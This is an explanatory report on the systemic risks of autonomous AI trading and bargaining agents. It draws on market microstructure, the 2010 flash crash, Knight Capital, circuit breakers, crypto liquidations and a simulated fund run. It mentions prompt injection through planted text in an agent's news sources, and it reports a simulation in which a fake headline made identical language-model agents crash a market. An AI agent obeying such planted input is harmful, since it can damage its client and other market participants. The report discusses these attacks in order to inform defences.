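# Autonomous AI agents in trading, negotiation and online marketplaces: safety and systemic risks

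## What trading, bargaining and buying agents are, and how far they are in use

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal through several steps and acts by itself, for example by placing an order or making a payment. Trading agents buy and sell financial assets such as shares and bonds. Bargaining agents exchange offers with another party until the two sides agree on a price or give up. Buying agents find and pay for products on behalf of a person or firm. An agent marketplace is a market in which software agents represent the buyers, the sellers or both.

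Computers have traded in financial markets for decades, but a single system can now do more of the work. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) sorts financial automation into three generations: software that executes fixed rules, software that makes predictions for people to act on, and agents that handle the steps from gathering information to acting on it. The generations overlap. For example, a bank may use an agent to propose a trade, a statistical model to forecast the risk, and a much older algorithm to split the order into small pieces.

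### How an order reaches a market

Most stock exchanges keep an order book, a running list of the prices at which traders are willing to buy and sell, with the number of shares at each price. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price a seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Traders who can wait add a limit order to the book, naming the worst price they will accept. Traders in a hurry send a market order, which the exchange matches at once against the best orders in the book.

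Suppose the bid for a share is £100.00, and sellers offer 300 shares at £100.02, 500 at £100.05 and 1,000 at £100.20. A buyer who places a market order for 1,000 shares gets all those at the first two prices and 200 at the third, paying about £100.07 on average. The ask rises by 18 pence to £100.20, and this rise is the order's price impact. An order for 100 shares would have left the ask at £100.02. Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much, which in this example is a few hundred shares.

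Much of a market's liquidity comes from market makers, firms that post a bid and an ask at the same time and earn the spread between them. They can lose heavily when prices move fast, so they tend to pull back when other traders most need them. An order that would barely move the price on a calm day can then move it sharply. This contributed to the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in under an hour.

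A program sends its orders through an API, an interface that lets one program send instructions to another. Each order states the asset, whether to buy or sell, the quantity, the order type and any price limit, but not the reasoning behind the trade. It usually goes first to a broker, whose software checks it against the client's funds and limits, and then to the exchange, which matches it with orders in its book and reports what traded.

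A buying agent accepts or declines the price an online shop posts, while two bargaining agents agree on a price by exchanging messages. Neither process uses an order book, and the final API call goes to a checkout or a payment service. A mistake in either is more likely to leave one person with the wrong goods or a bad deal than to change the price for everybody.

### Three kinds of automated decision-maker

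A fixed-rule program carries out instructions that a person wrote in advance, such as "sell if the price drops 5 per cent below what we paid". Anyone who has the code and the inputs can work out what it will do, but they cannot tell from the code alone what will happen when the program interacts with other programs or receives data of a kind its author never considered. For example, if a thousand investors run the same selling rule, the first few sales can trigger the rest.

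In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to repeat the actions that brought it the most reward. The designer specifies the possible actions (say, a set of prices to quote) and the reward (say, profit), and the program develops its strategy through training. A simple version keeps an estimate of the profit from each action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. It then moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the profit it made. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, so an estimate of 50 rises to 53 if the action earns 80.

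One can predict that such a program will move towards profitable strategies, but not which one it will settle on. Thierry Foucault, an economist at HEC Paris, described this problem on an Atlanta Fed conference panel, *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). He and his colleagues let learning algorithms set the price of an asset, and the algorithms typically settled on prices that were not the most competitive. The researchers could easily describe the algorithms' behaviour but found it very difficult to predict or explain. Foucault worries that regulators will struggle to write new rules if they cannot predict how such programs will respond to them.

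Language-model agents use an AI model trained on text to make decisions by reasoning over the context they receive in words. Their owner can give instructions in ordinary language ("keep this portfolio cautious"), and they can respond to news that no rule covers. This flexibility also means that nobody can work out a single decision in advance from the instruction. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes public trading contests in which models given identical instructions made very different decisions: Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini readily bet on falling ones, and Qwen took large positions with borrowed money. Language-model agents also write out reasons for their choices, which help a reviewer but may not match what actually produced those choices.

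General tendencies may be easier to predict than single decisions. At the Atlanta Fed panel, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky, a research fellow at MIT, described testing language models on seven thinly disguised financial crises, from the Great Depression onwards. He said the models underreacted to the real crises and overreacted to trivial events. He attributes this to the training text, because the people who wrote it also predict worst at turning points. He called the work purely experimental. If he is right, models from rival companies could share this weakness, because they are trained on much the same text.

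These labels refer to what makes the decision at the moment of trading. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and a language-model agent may pass its order to a fixed-rule program to execute.

### One turn of the agent's loop

Gong divides a financial agent into four layers: data perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control. In use, the layers run in a loop. For example, an agent might manage £1 million of shares for a client who wants no more than 5 per cent of the money in any one company.

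1. **Read.** The agent takes in prices, its current holdings and the news. Today a carmaker, in which it holds £30,000 of shares, reports strong sales. A person can decide beforehand which sources the agent may use. An outsider can also strike here, by planting text in one of those sources that makes the agent follow the outsider's instructions (prompt injection).
2. **Reason.** The agent weighs whether the price already reflects the news, and may call on other tools, such as a forecasting model or a search through past company filings. A person can read this reasoning, if there is time.
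3. **Choose an action.** The agent proposes to buy another £15,000 of the carmaker's shares, and attaches its reasons and an estimate of the risk. A person can approve, change or refuse the proposal before anything reaches the market.
4. **Call the API.** Ordinary code outside the model checks the order against the client's limits. A purchase of £15,000 would bring the holding to 4.5 per cent and goes through. A purchase of £25,000 would bring it to 5.5 per cent, and the code would block it however good the agent's argument was.
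5. **Observe the result.** The exchange reports what traded and at what price, the agent updates its records, and the loop starts again. A person who watches the reports can stop the agent with a kill switch, but the completed trades will usually stand.

Gong describes how an agent's proposal becomes a trade as q = Λ(D; A, S), where D is the proposal and q is what the agent actually trades. Λ stands for the approvals, limits and checks in between. A measures how far the agent may act without approval, and S measures how well people can reconstruct its decisions and step in, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Two agents with identical proposals can therefore affect a market quite differently if one has to wait an hour for a signature and the other can trade within a second.

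Approval at the third step is the tightest of these controls but also the slowest. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* reports that Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England thinks it unlikely that a person can realistically check every action an agent takes. Some regulated firms agree. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants at meetings in late 2025 wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. That would mean relying less on the third step and more on the fourth and fifth, and on tests before the agent starts work.

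### Systemic risk and the fire sale

All the controls in that loop protect one client of one firm. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads through the financial system and damages the wider economy, even if each firm behaves sensibly. The standard example is a fire sale, in which owners have to sell quickly at whatever price they can get.

Suppose two funds hold the same share. A client of the first fund withdraws money, so the fund sells £20 million of the share, and the price falls by 4 per cent. The second fund faces no withdrawals, but before the fall it held £100 million of the share, bought partly with a £78 million loan. Its lender requires the debt to stay at or below 80 per cent of the holding's value. After the fall the holding is worth £96 million and the debt is just over 81 per cent of that. To get back to 80 per cent, the fund must sell £6 million of shares and use the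 money to repay part of the loan. If price impact is proportional to the size of the sale, this lowers the price by another 1.2 per cent, the debt exceeds the limit again, and the fund has to sell a further £4.3 million.

Here each round of selling is smaller than the last, and the selling gradually stops. In a market half as liquid, the first sale would lower the price by 8 per cent, and the second fund would have to sell £22 million, which is more than the first sale.

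Nobody in this example made a mistake. The first fund paid its client, the second kept to its loan agreement, and the lender protected its own money. But none of them bears the losses that its actions cause the others, so none has a reason to hold back. The wider economy suffers if the losses reach banks and make them lend less.

AI agents could make such a chain faster and make more of its links react alike. Gong proposes measuring the second danger by calculating how closely the trades of each pair of agents in a market move together, then averaging the results across all pairs. In Gong's model, the average rises when agents respond to the same signals on the same timescale or depend on the same suppliers, and falls when their models and data differ. These are plausible assumptions, but Gong has not calibrated the model to any real market.

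Kedrosky told the Atlanta Fed panel that in one of his simulations, AI systems needed to make up only about 6 per cent of the market, or even less, before it became synchronised and went through a series of crises. That figure comes from an experimental model and is not suitable as a safety limit, but it suggests that the risk isn't necessarily small just because autonomous traders make up a small share of the market.

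### How far deployment has gone

The most detailed evidence on agents in one country's financial firms is the survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, ran it jointly and published it on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, but only 105 completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents. The percentages below refer to those 105, and the numbers of firms are calculated from the percentages.

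| Level of autonomy | What the agent may do | Share of full-survey respondents | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Inform or recommend; people decide and act | 80% | 84 |
| Action within set rules | Carry out actions inside predefined limits | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

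The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one firm can run several kinds of agent and so count at more than one level. Another 14 per cent of the firms planned to introduce agents within a year.

These figures describe the firms that answered, not the whole sector, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also cautions. Whittaker's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* noted when the survey opened that it was voluntary, and firms that are keen on AI may have been more willing to complete it. But firms were reporting to their supervisors, so they may have understated how autonomous their systems are. The figures also count a global bank and a small insurer equally, so "2 per cent" could mean two start-ups or two very large firms. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten largest respondents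 accounted for 43 per cent of all reported AI systems and 62 per cent of the most important ones.

Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of adoption cautiously because the term "agent" has no clear definition. In the international survey behind the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52 per cent of financial-sector respondents reported adopting agents, 29 per cent in pilots and 23 per cent at a larger scale, according to Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). The gap between 52 and 80 per cent may reflect differences in who answered and what they counted as an agent as much as any British lead.

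The survey's question about particular tasks is more useful here, because "executing a trade" is less open to interpretation than "agent". DIGIT reports that, for each task, no more than 9 per cent of the full-survey respondents, or about nine firms, expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year.

Some traders also expect the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), a November report for the trade publication Risk.net. Traders have an obvious interest in that forecast, but their employers' practice supports it for now. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an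 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on a Financial Times report of 13 November. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also considers agents' role in systemically important functions limited so far, though it warns about what wider use could bring.

Agents now mostly do office work. In the UK survey, tools for general productivity and for writing code were the most common. Sixteen per cent of the full-survey respondents used agents for automated messages to customers, or 34 per cent including planned deployments. Reuters lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office functions as uses for agents. Investment firms also use them for research. Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research* describes a system at the asset manager Man Group in which one agent proposes trading ideas,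 a second writes the code to test them and a third checks the statistics. The hedge fund Balyasny says an agent cut one type of economic scenario analysis from two days to about 30 minutes. These accounts, which come from the firms themselves, show that an agent can influence a trade without placing it if the person who approves the trade relies on the agent's research.

Firms whose agents never trade can still share a weakness if they depend on the same providers. Lewis Silkin reports that the three largest providers of cloud and computing services accounted for 79 per cent of the relationships that firms listed, and the three largest providers of AI models through an API for 54 per cent. This concentration creates the conditions for common-model risk, in which many agents err together because they run on the same few AI models or data sources. Legal 500 reports that 81 per cent of firms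 relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms for the most important systems they bought from outside.

The survey covers financial firms, so it leaves out the agents that private people use to shop, pay or trade. Companies have brought several pilots of agent-made payments to the FCA's testing programmes, and the FCA's *The Mills Review* predicts that consumers will soon have agents that act on their behalf. Some financial institutions, however, have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, Business Quarter reports. Kedrosky told the Atlanta Fed panel in May 2026 that private traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets where people bet on future events, already run AI-driven bots that keep adapting their strategies, and that chances of a profit disappear as quickly as they emerge.

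## Automated trading before AI agents: the 2010 flash crash and the Knight Capital failure

Few financial firms let AI agents place trades yet, so the best evidence of how automated traders can harm a real market comes from older, fixed-rule programs. US regulators investigated two failures in detail. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, many programs together drove prices down, although each worked as designed. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders.

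### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The main account of the crash is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, wrote it with staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and published it that September.

The crash began in E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. One contract was then worth about $55,000. Fund managers sell E-Minis to protect themselves against a market fall without selling their shares. If E-Minis fall and become cheap compared with the shares, traders called arbitrageurs buy the E-Minis and sell the shares, which pushes share prices down too.

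Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5 per cent. The buy orders in the E-Mini order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual orders with algorithms that took account of price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it used an algorithm programmed to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

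Such a rule treats heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves and volume rises to 50,000, the algorithm sells 4,500, even though no new buyer has arrived.

The likely first buyers that afternoon included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of these, competing with the algorithm, and traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total. The algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The E-Mini fell about 3 per cent in those four minutes, and trades by arbitrageurs spread a similar fall to the stock market.

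Then the fast traders began to trade with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The buy orders in the book fell to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-Minis trade, paused trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* (*Journal of Finance*, 2017) that the safeguard protects against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell or buy once the price reaches a certain level. It starts when such a chain would move the E-Mini by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6 per cent that afternoon. Traders can add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the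 price at which trading restarts. In those five seconds, some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers came forward, and the price soon began to rise.

The selling algorithm kept running until about 2:51 p.m. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and roughly 40,000 afterwards, while prices were rising rapidly. The market could evidently absorb the selling once enough buyers had returned.

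The second crisis was in individual shares. At about 2:45 p.m., many market makers' systems automatically stopped trading because prices had moved too far. Staff had to decide whether to restart them. They wondered whether the prices were errors, and whether exchanges might later cancel one half of a trade and leave their firms exposed on the other. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms widened their spreads or offered to trade less, and a significant number left the market.

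The market makers' stub quotes remained in the order book. These are placeholder prices, set far from the market price, that let a firm meet its duty to quote without intending to trade. Market orders from ordinary investors used up the better prices and then filled at the stub quotes, so some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later agreed to cancel these trades.

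The broad market recovered quickly. According to initial figures the SEC (2010) presented that May, the E-Mini was 4.4 per cent below the previous day's close at 2:40 p.m., 9.2 per cent at its lowest point, 5.1 per cent at 3:00 and 3.5 per cent at 4:00.

### Who or what caused the crash

The regulators traced the crash to the large sale and the way other programs responded to it. The seller, Waddell & Reed, disagreed. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it said its trades made up only about 1 per cent of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the trades accounted for less than 9 per cent of trading even while the seller's program was running. Both companies had an interest in playing down the sale.

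Their percentages are also a poor measure of selling pressure, because volume counts the same contract again each time fast traders pass it on. A better measure is the net trading of investors who meant to keep their new positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the sellers among them sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while the buyers bought only about 50,000 more than they sold. The algorithm's 35,000 contracts were more than enough to account for the gap of about 30,000, but they were less than half of the net selling, so investors other than the fund company did most of it.

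The role of the high-frequency traders is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues had records showing the account behind every trade. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts from their behaviour on the three days before the crash, and found little evidence that the second-by-second relationship between those accounts' holdings and the price changed during the crash. Together, the accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts over the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

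In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The published version draws no causal conclusion from the relationship between these traders' holdings and prices, because each affects the other.

It also cites studies that point to other factors. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argue that arbitrage between the E-Mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down, which would have removed a source of buyers. David Easley and his co-authors found warning signs in the flow of orders hours before the crash. The data company Nanex claimed that all of the seller's orders waited in the book for buyers, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half were market orders.

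None of these explanations requires any program to have malfunctioned. A firm could have tested its own program on an ordinary day and found nothing wrong.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a large broker that accounted for about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the malfunction in SMARS, the software Knight used to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges.

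SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders if switched on.

In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once activated that old function. A technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers when copying the new code, and Knight had no procedure that required a second person to check.

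On 1 August, between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and to an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before trading began.

The seven updated servers then handled their orders correctly, while the eighth activated Power Peg. SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders to the exchanges. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

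Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened. But Knight's monitoring tool did not show the relevant limits or raise automatic alarms, and its reports lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers looked for the fault while the system was still trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions. The orders also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

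### The limits that Rule 15c3-5 required

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers that connect to exchanges to have systems that block orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a pre-set credit or capital limit. The systems must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

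Knight had limits, but they could not stop SMARS. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block new orders. A cap on prices did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212 customer orders. Knight also did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, a comparison that would have shown millions going out for a few hundred coming in.

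Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in an earlier mistake in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real quotes. It fixed that system but did not consider broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SMARS case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

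### What a firm's own limits can catch

A working limit would have stopped Knight's error early, because the error was visible inside the firm. Knight also bore a very large loss, so it had a strong reason to prevent a repeat.

The 2010 sale would probably have passed the same checks. According to CME Group, it was a genuine attempt to protect a $75 billion portfolio, and the algorithm sold the number of contracts its user had asked for. Somebody would have needed to know how few buyers remained and how other firms' programs would respond to see the danger. People outside the firm also bore much of the cost, including investors whose shares sold at absurd prices before the exchanges cancelled the trades.

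A safeguard that protects one firm can harm the market as a whole. The market makers' automatic pauses worked as intended on 6 May, but so many firms stopped trading at once that other investors had almost nobody to trade with. A kill switch for AI agents could have the same effect if it removed many buyers along with the sellers.

### How reacting alike enlarges a fall

A simple calculation shows why it matters how many traders respond in the same way. Suppose each 1 per cent fall in a price triggers sales that cause a further fall of *g* per cent. An initial fall of *x* then causes a second fall of *gx*, which causes a third of *g*²*x*, and so on. If *g* is below 1, the total is

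*x* + *gx* + *g*²*x* + … = *x* / (1 − *g*).

For illustration, let *g* equal the share of traders who react alike, so that a share of 40 per cent gives a *g* of 0.4. An initial fall of 1 per cent then grows as follows:

| Share of traders who react alike | Total fall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% |
| 40% | 1.67% |
| 60% | 2.50% |
| 80% | 5.00% |
| 90% | 10.00% |

As the share rises, the fall deepens slowly at first and then very fast. Raising the share from 0 to 40 per cent adds two-thirds of a percentage point to the fall, but raising it from 80 to 90 per cent adds five points. If *g* reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, because each round of selling is at least as large as the last and nothing in the model stops the fall.

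These numbers are not forecasts. The model leaves out the buyers who usually end a fall by stepping in when a price looks cheap. It also keeps *g* constant, whereas on 6 May each sale moved the price more as the order book emptied. It does not represent time, so it cannot show the benefit of a pause that lets buyers arrive.

Equating *g* with a share of traders is also a strong assumption. It means that if all traders reacted alike, each 1 per cent fall would cause another of exactly 1 per cent. In reality the effect also depends on how much each trader sells and how liquid the market is, so a small group with large borrowed positions could produce a high *g*. This may partly explain why Paul Kedrosky's simulated market could become unstable when AI systems made up only about 6 per cent of it. In the simple formula, a 6 per cent share would turn a 1 per cent fall into one of just 1.06 per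 cent.

### The trading halts adopted after 2010

Trading halts are meant to interrupt this process from outside. The New York Stock Exchange already had pauses for individual stocks in 2010, but they applied only to trading on that exchange. After the crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on single-stock pauses that would apply across the market. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that a trial began in June 2010, followed in September by a trial of new rules for cancelling trades. The pauses first covered S&P 500 stocks. If a stock's price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes.

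The exchanges later replaced these pauses with a system called Limit Up-Limit Down and tightened the halts for the whole market. Together with the futures exchange's own safeguard, these are the main US circuit breakers, rules that pause trading when prices move too far or too fast:

| Circuit breaker | What starts it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Futures exchange's safeguard (as in 2010) | A chain of stop orders would move the E-Mini more than 6 points | E-Mini trading pauses for 5 seconds, then restarts with an auction |
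| Limit Up-Limit Down | A stock reaches the edge of a price band, usually 5% either side of its recent average for large companies | No trades can take place outside the band; if the stock stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for 5 minutes |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | All stock trading stops for 15 minutes at the first two levels (unless it is nearly closing time) and for the rest of the day at the third |

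The price bands directly address the worst trades of 2010, because they stop an order from running through an empty book to a stub quote of a penny. Today's rules would also have triggered a market-wide halt. According to the SEC's initial figures, the S&P 500 fell as much as 8.6 per cent below the previous close, which is past today's first level but short of the 10 per cent level in force at the time.

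Faster or more uniform traders could still cause a crash before these rules stop them. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, recorded how three language models traded a single position, then filled a simulated market with agents that made the same decisions. One fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because the agents all sold their whole positions within one decision cycle. Limit Up-Limit Down did not pause trading in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline.

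In a separate test without an attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash roughly the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. Two controls outside the model removed both effects: an automatic order freeze that did not wait for the model to respond, and hard limits on losses. These results come from a simulation, and real markets have a wider variety of traders, but they suggest that rules based on a stock's price need to work alongside controls on each agent.

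### A market without common halts

Cryptocurrency markets show what can happen when each exchange relies mainly on rules to protect itself. Many crypto traders use perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. A trader might put down $1,000 to bet $10,000 on bitcoin. A 10 per cent fall would wipe out that deposit, so the exchange's software forcibly closes the position before the loss gets that far, which is called liquidation. Liquidation requires selling, so it can start a fire sale.

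On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin dropped from $122,574 to a low of $104,783, more than 14 per cent, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that exchanges liquidated over $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, the largest total in crypto's history. Traders' own losses were smaller, because that figure is the full size of the positions, much of it borrowed. One coin, ATOM, briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance, much as some US shares had traded for a penny in 2010.

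Exchanges keep insurance funds to cover losses that exceed a trader's deposit. When a fund runs out, an exchange can close the profitable positions of traders on the other side, which is called auto-deleveraging. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes the October crash as the largest use of this method so far, with several exchanges using it at the same time. One of them, Hyperliquid, closed about $2 billion of positions this way that day, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026).

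Auto-deleveraging keeps an exchange solvent, but it can shift risk to traders. Suppose a trader owns bitcoin and has also bet that its price will fall, to protect against losses. If the exchange closes that bet halfway through a crash, the trader loses that protection and may sell the bitcoin too.

FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* contrasts crypto markets with traditional ones, which have circuit breakers, central bodies that guarantee trades, and strict limits on borrowing by ordinary investors. Crypto trading is spread across exchanges with inconsistent practices. If one exchange paused trading on its own, its customers could rush to sell elsewhere.

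Common halts might not have prevented the crash. The tariff was real news, so some of the fall may have been justified, and a pause does not reduce anybody's debt. High borrowing probably mattered at least as much as the lack of common halts. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, a 2026 paper that uses October 2025 as a case study, calls the process "subcritical branching" in its title. The term means that each forced sale triggers fewer than one more on average (*g* is below 1). Such a chain eventually dies out, but it can still do great damage if the first fall is large or *g* is close to 1.

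The causes of the October crash are also harder to establish. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's early analysis, lists a deliberate attack, a systemic failure and too much borrowing among the possible explanations. In 2010 US regulators could see which account was behind every E-Mini trade, but Binance no longer publishes its records of individual liquidations, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026). Researchers who rely on free public data therefore have to infer them from changes in the number of open contracts and in order flow.

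## A simulated run on an investment fund by AI investors

A simulation lets researchers rerun events with different traders, which investigators of a real crash cannot do. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) put AI investors into a simplified investment fund and recorded how many took their money out. Some investors learned by trial and error, and others ran on a language model. The four economists work at Germany's central bank, Stanford University, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the University of Naples. The ECB published the paper but does not necessarily share its views.

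### The redemption game

A mutual fund pools many people's money and invests it. Investors can leave by redeeming their shares, which means returning them to the fund for their current value in cash. The fund may have to sell assets to pay, and if they are hard to sell quickly, it gets less for them than they are worth. The investor who leaves still receives the full current value, so those who stay bear the loss.

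The fund in the game has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them decide, once and at the same time, whether to redeem or stay, and the other 20 always stay. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that 1, the fund has to use up assets worth 1.25. The remaining assets earn a return that depends on the strength of the fund's investments, θ (theta), which runs from 0 to 1. If *W* investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

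(50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*) × 2θ.

The fraction is the assets left per remaining investor. For example, if 20 investors redeem, the fund uses up half of its 50 units, leaving 25 for the remaining 30 investors, or 0.83 each. The table shows what one active investor receives.

| Strength θ | Redeem | Stay, nobody else redeems | Stay, 10 others redeem | Stay, 20 others redeem | Stay, all 29 others redeem |
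|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (weak) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 (intermediate) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 (strong) | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.05 |

When θ is below 0.5, redeeming pays more whatever the others do, so theory predicts that all 30 investors will redeem. When θ is above about 0.76 (the paper gives 0.77), staying pays more even if everyone else redeems, so it predicts that all will stay.

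Between those values, an investor's best choice depends on what the other investors do. At 0.6, an investor who expects everyone to stay should stay and earn 1.20, and one who expects everyone to leave should redeem and take 1. Either expectation comes true if all investors share it, and theory does not determine which one they will share. Economists use the same kind of game to study bank runs and currency attacks.

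Anand and colleagues also ran a version with default risk, in which θ is the probability that the investments succeed. If they fail, investors who stayed get nothing. At θ = 0.8 with nobody redeeming, staying pays 2 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which still averages 1.60. An investor who cares only about the average should therefore make the same decision in both versions.

### How Q-learning works

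The trial-and-error investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each investor has separate estimates for redeeming and staying at each level of θ, but does not know the payoff formula. After each episode, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × payoff received.

The learning rate α was 0.1 in the main experiment. Suppose θ is 0.8 and an investor's estimate for staying is 1.60, which is correct if everybody stays. The investor stays and receives 0 because the fund defaults, so the estimate falls to 0.9 × 1.60 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.44. If the investor stays again and receives 2, the estimate rises to 0.9 × 1.44 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.50. The estimate for redeeming settles at 1, because redeeming always pays 1.

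An investor explores when it chooses at random instead of following its estimates. The probability that it explores starts at almost 100 per cent and falls a little with every episode, to about 37 per cent after 100,000 episodes and below 1 per cent when training ends after 500,000.

### The hot stove effect

This way of learning can go wrong through the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold stoves too. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, explains that learners discover when they have overrated an option because they try it again, but they never discover that they have underrated one because they avoid it.

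In one of Denrell's examples, an option pays zero on average. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the results were good but only once more if they were bad. If the first two results average +1, the average of all 12 results will be about +0.17. If the first two average −1, the average of all three will be about −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so learners underrate the option on average, even though each one averages its own results correctly.

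In the fund, five defaults in a row would lower an investor's estimated payoff from staying from 1.60 to 0.94, below the payoff of 1 from redeeming. At θ = 0.8, the chance of this is 1 in 3,125 for any given five episodes, but training is long enough for it to happen several times. The investor then redeems, and updates its estimate for staying only when it explores.

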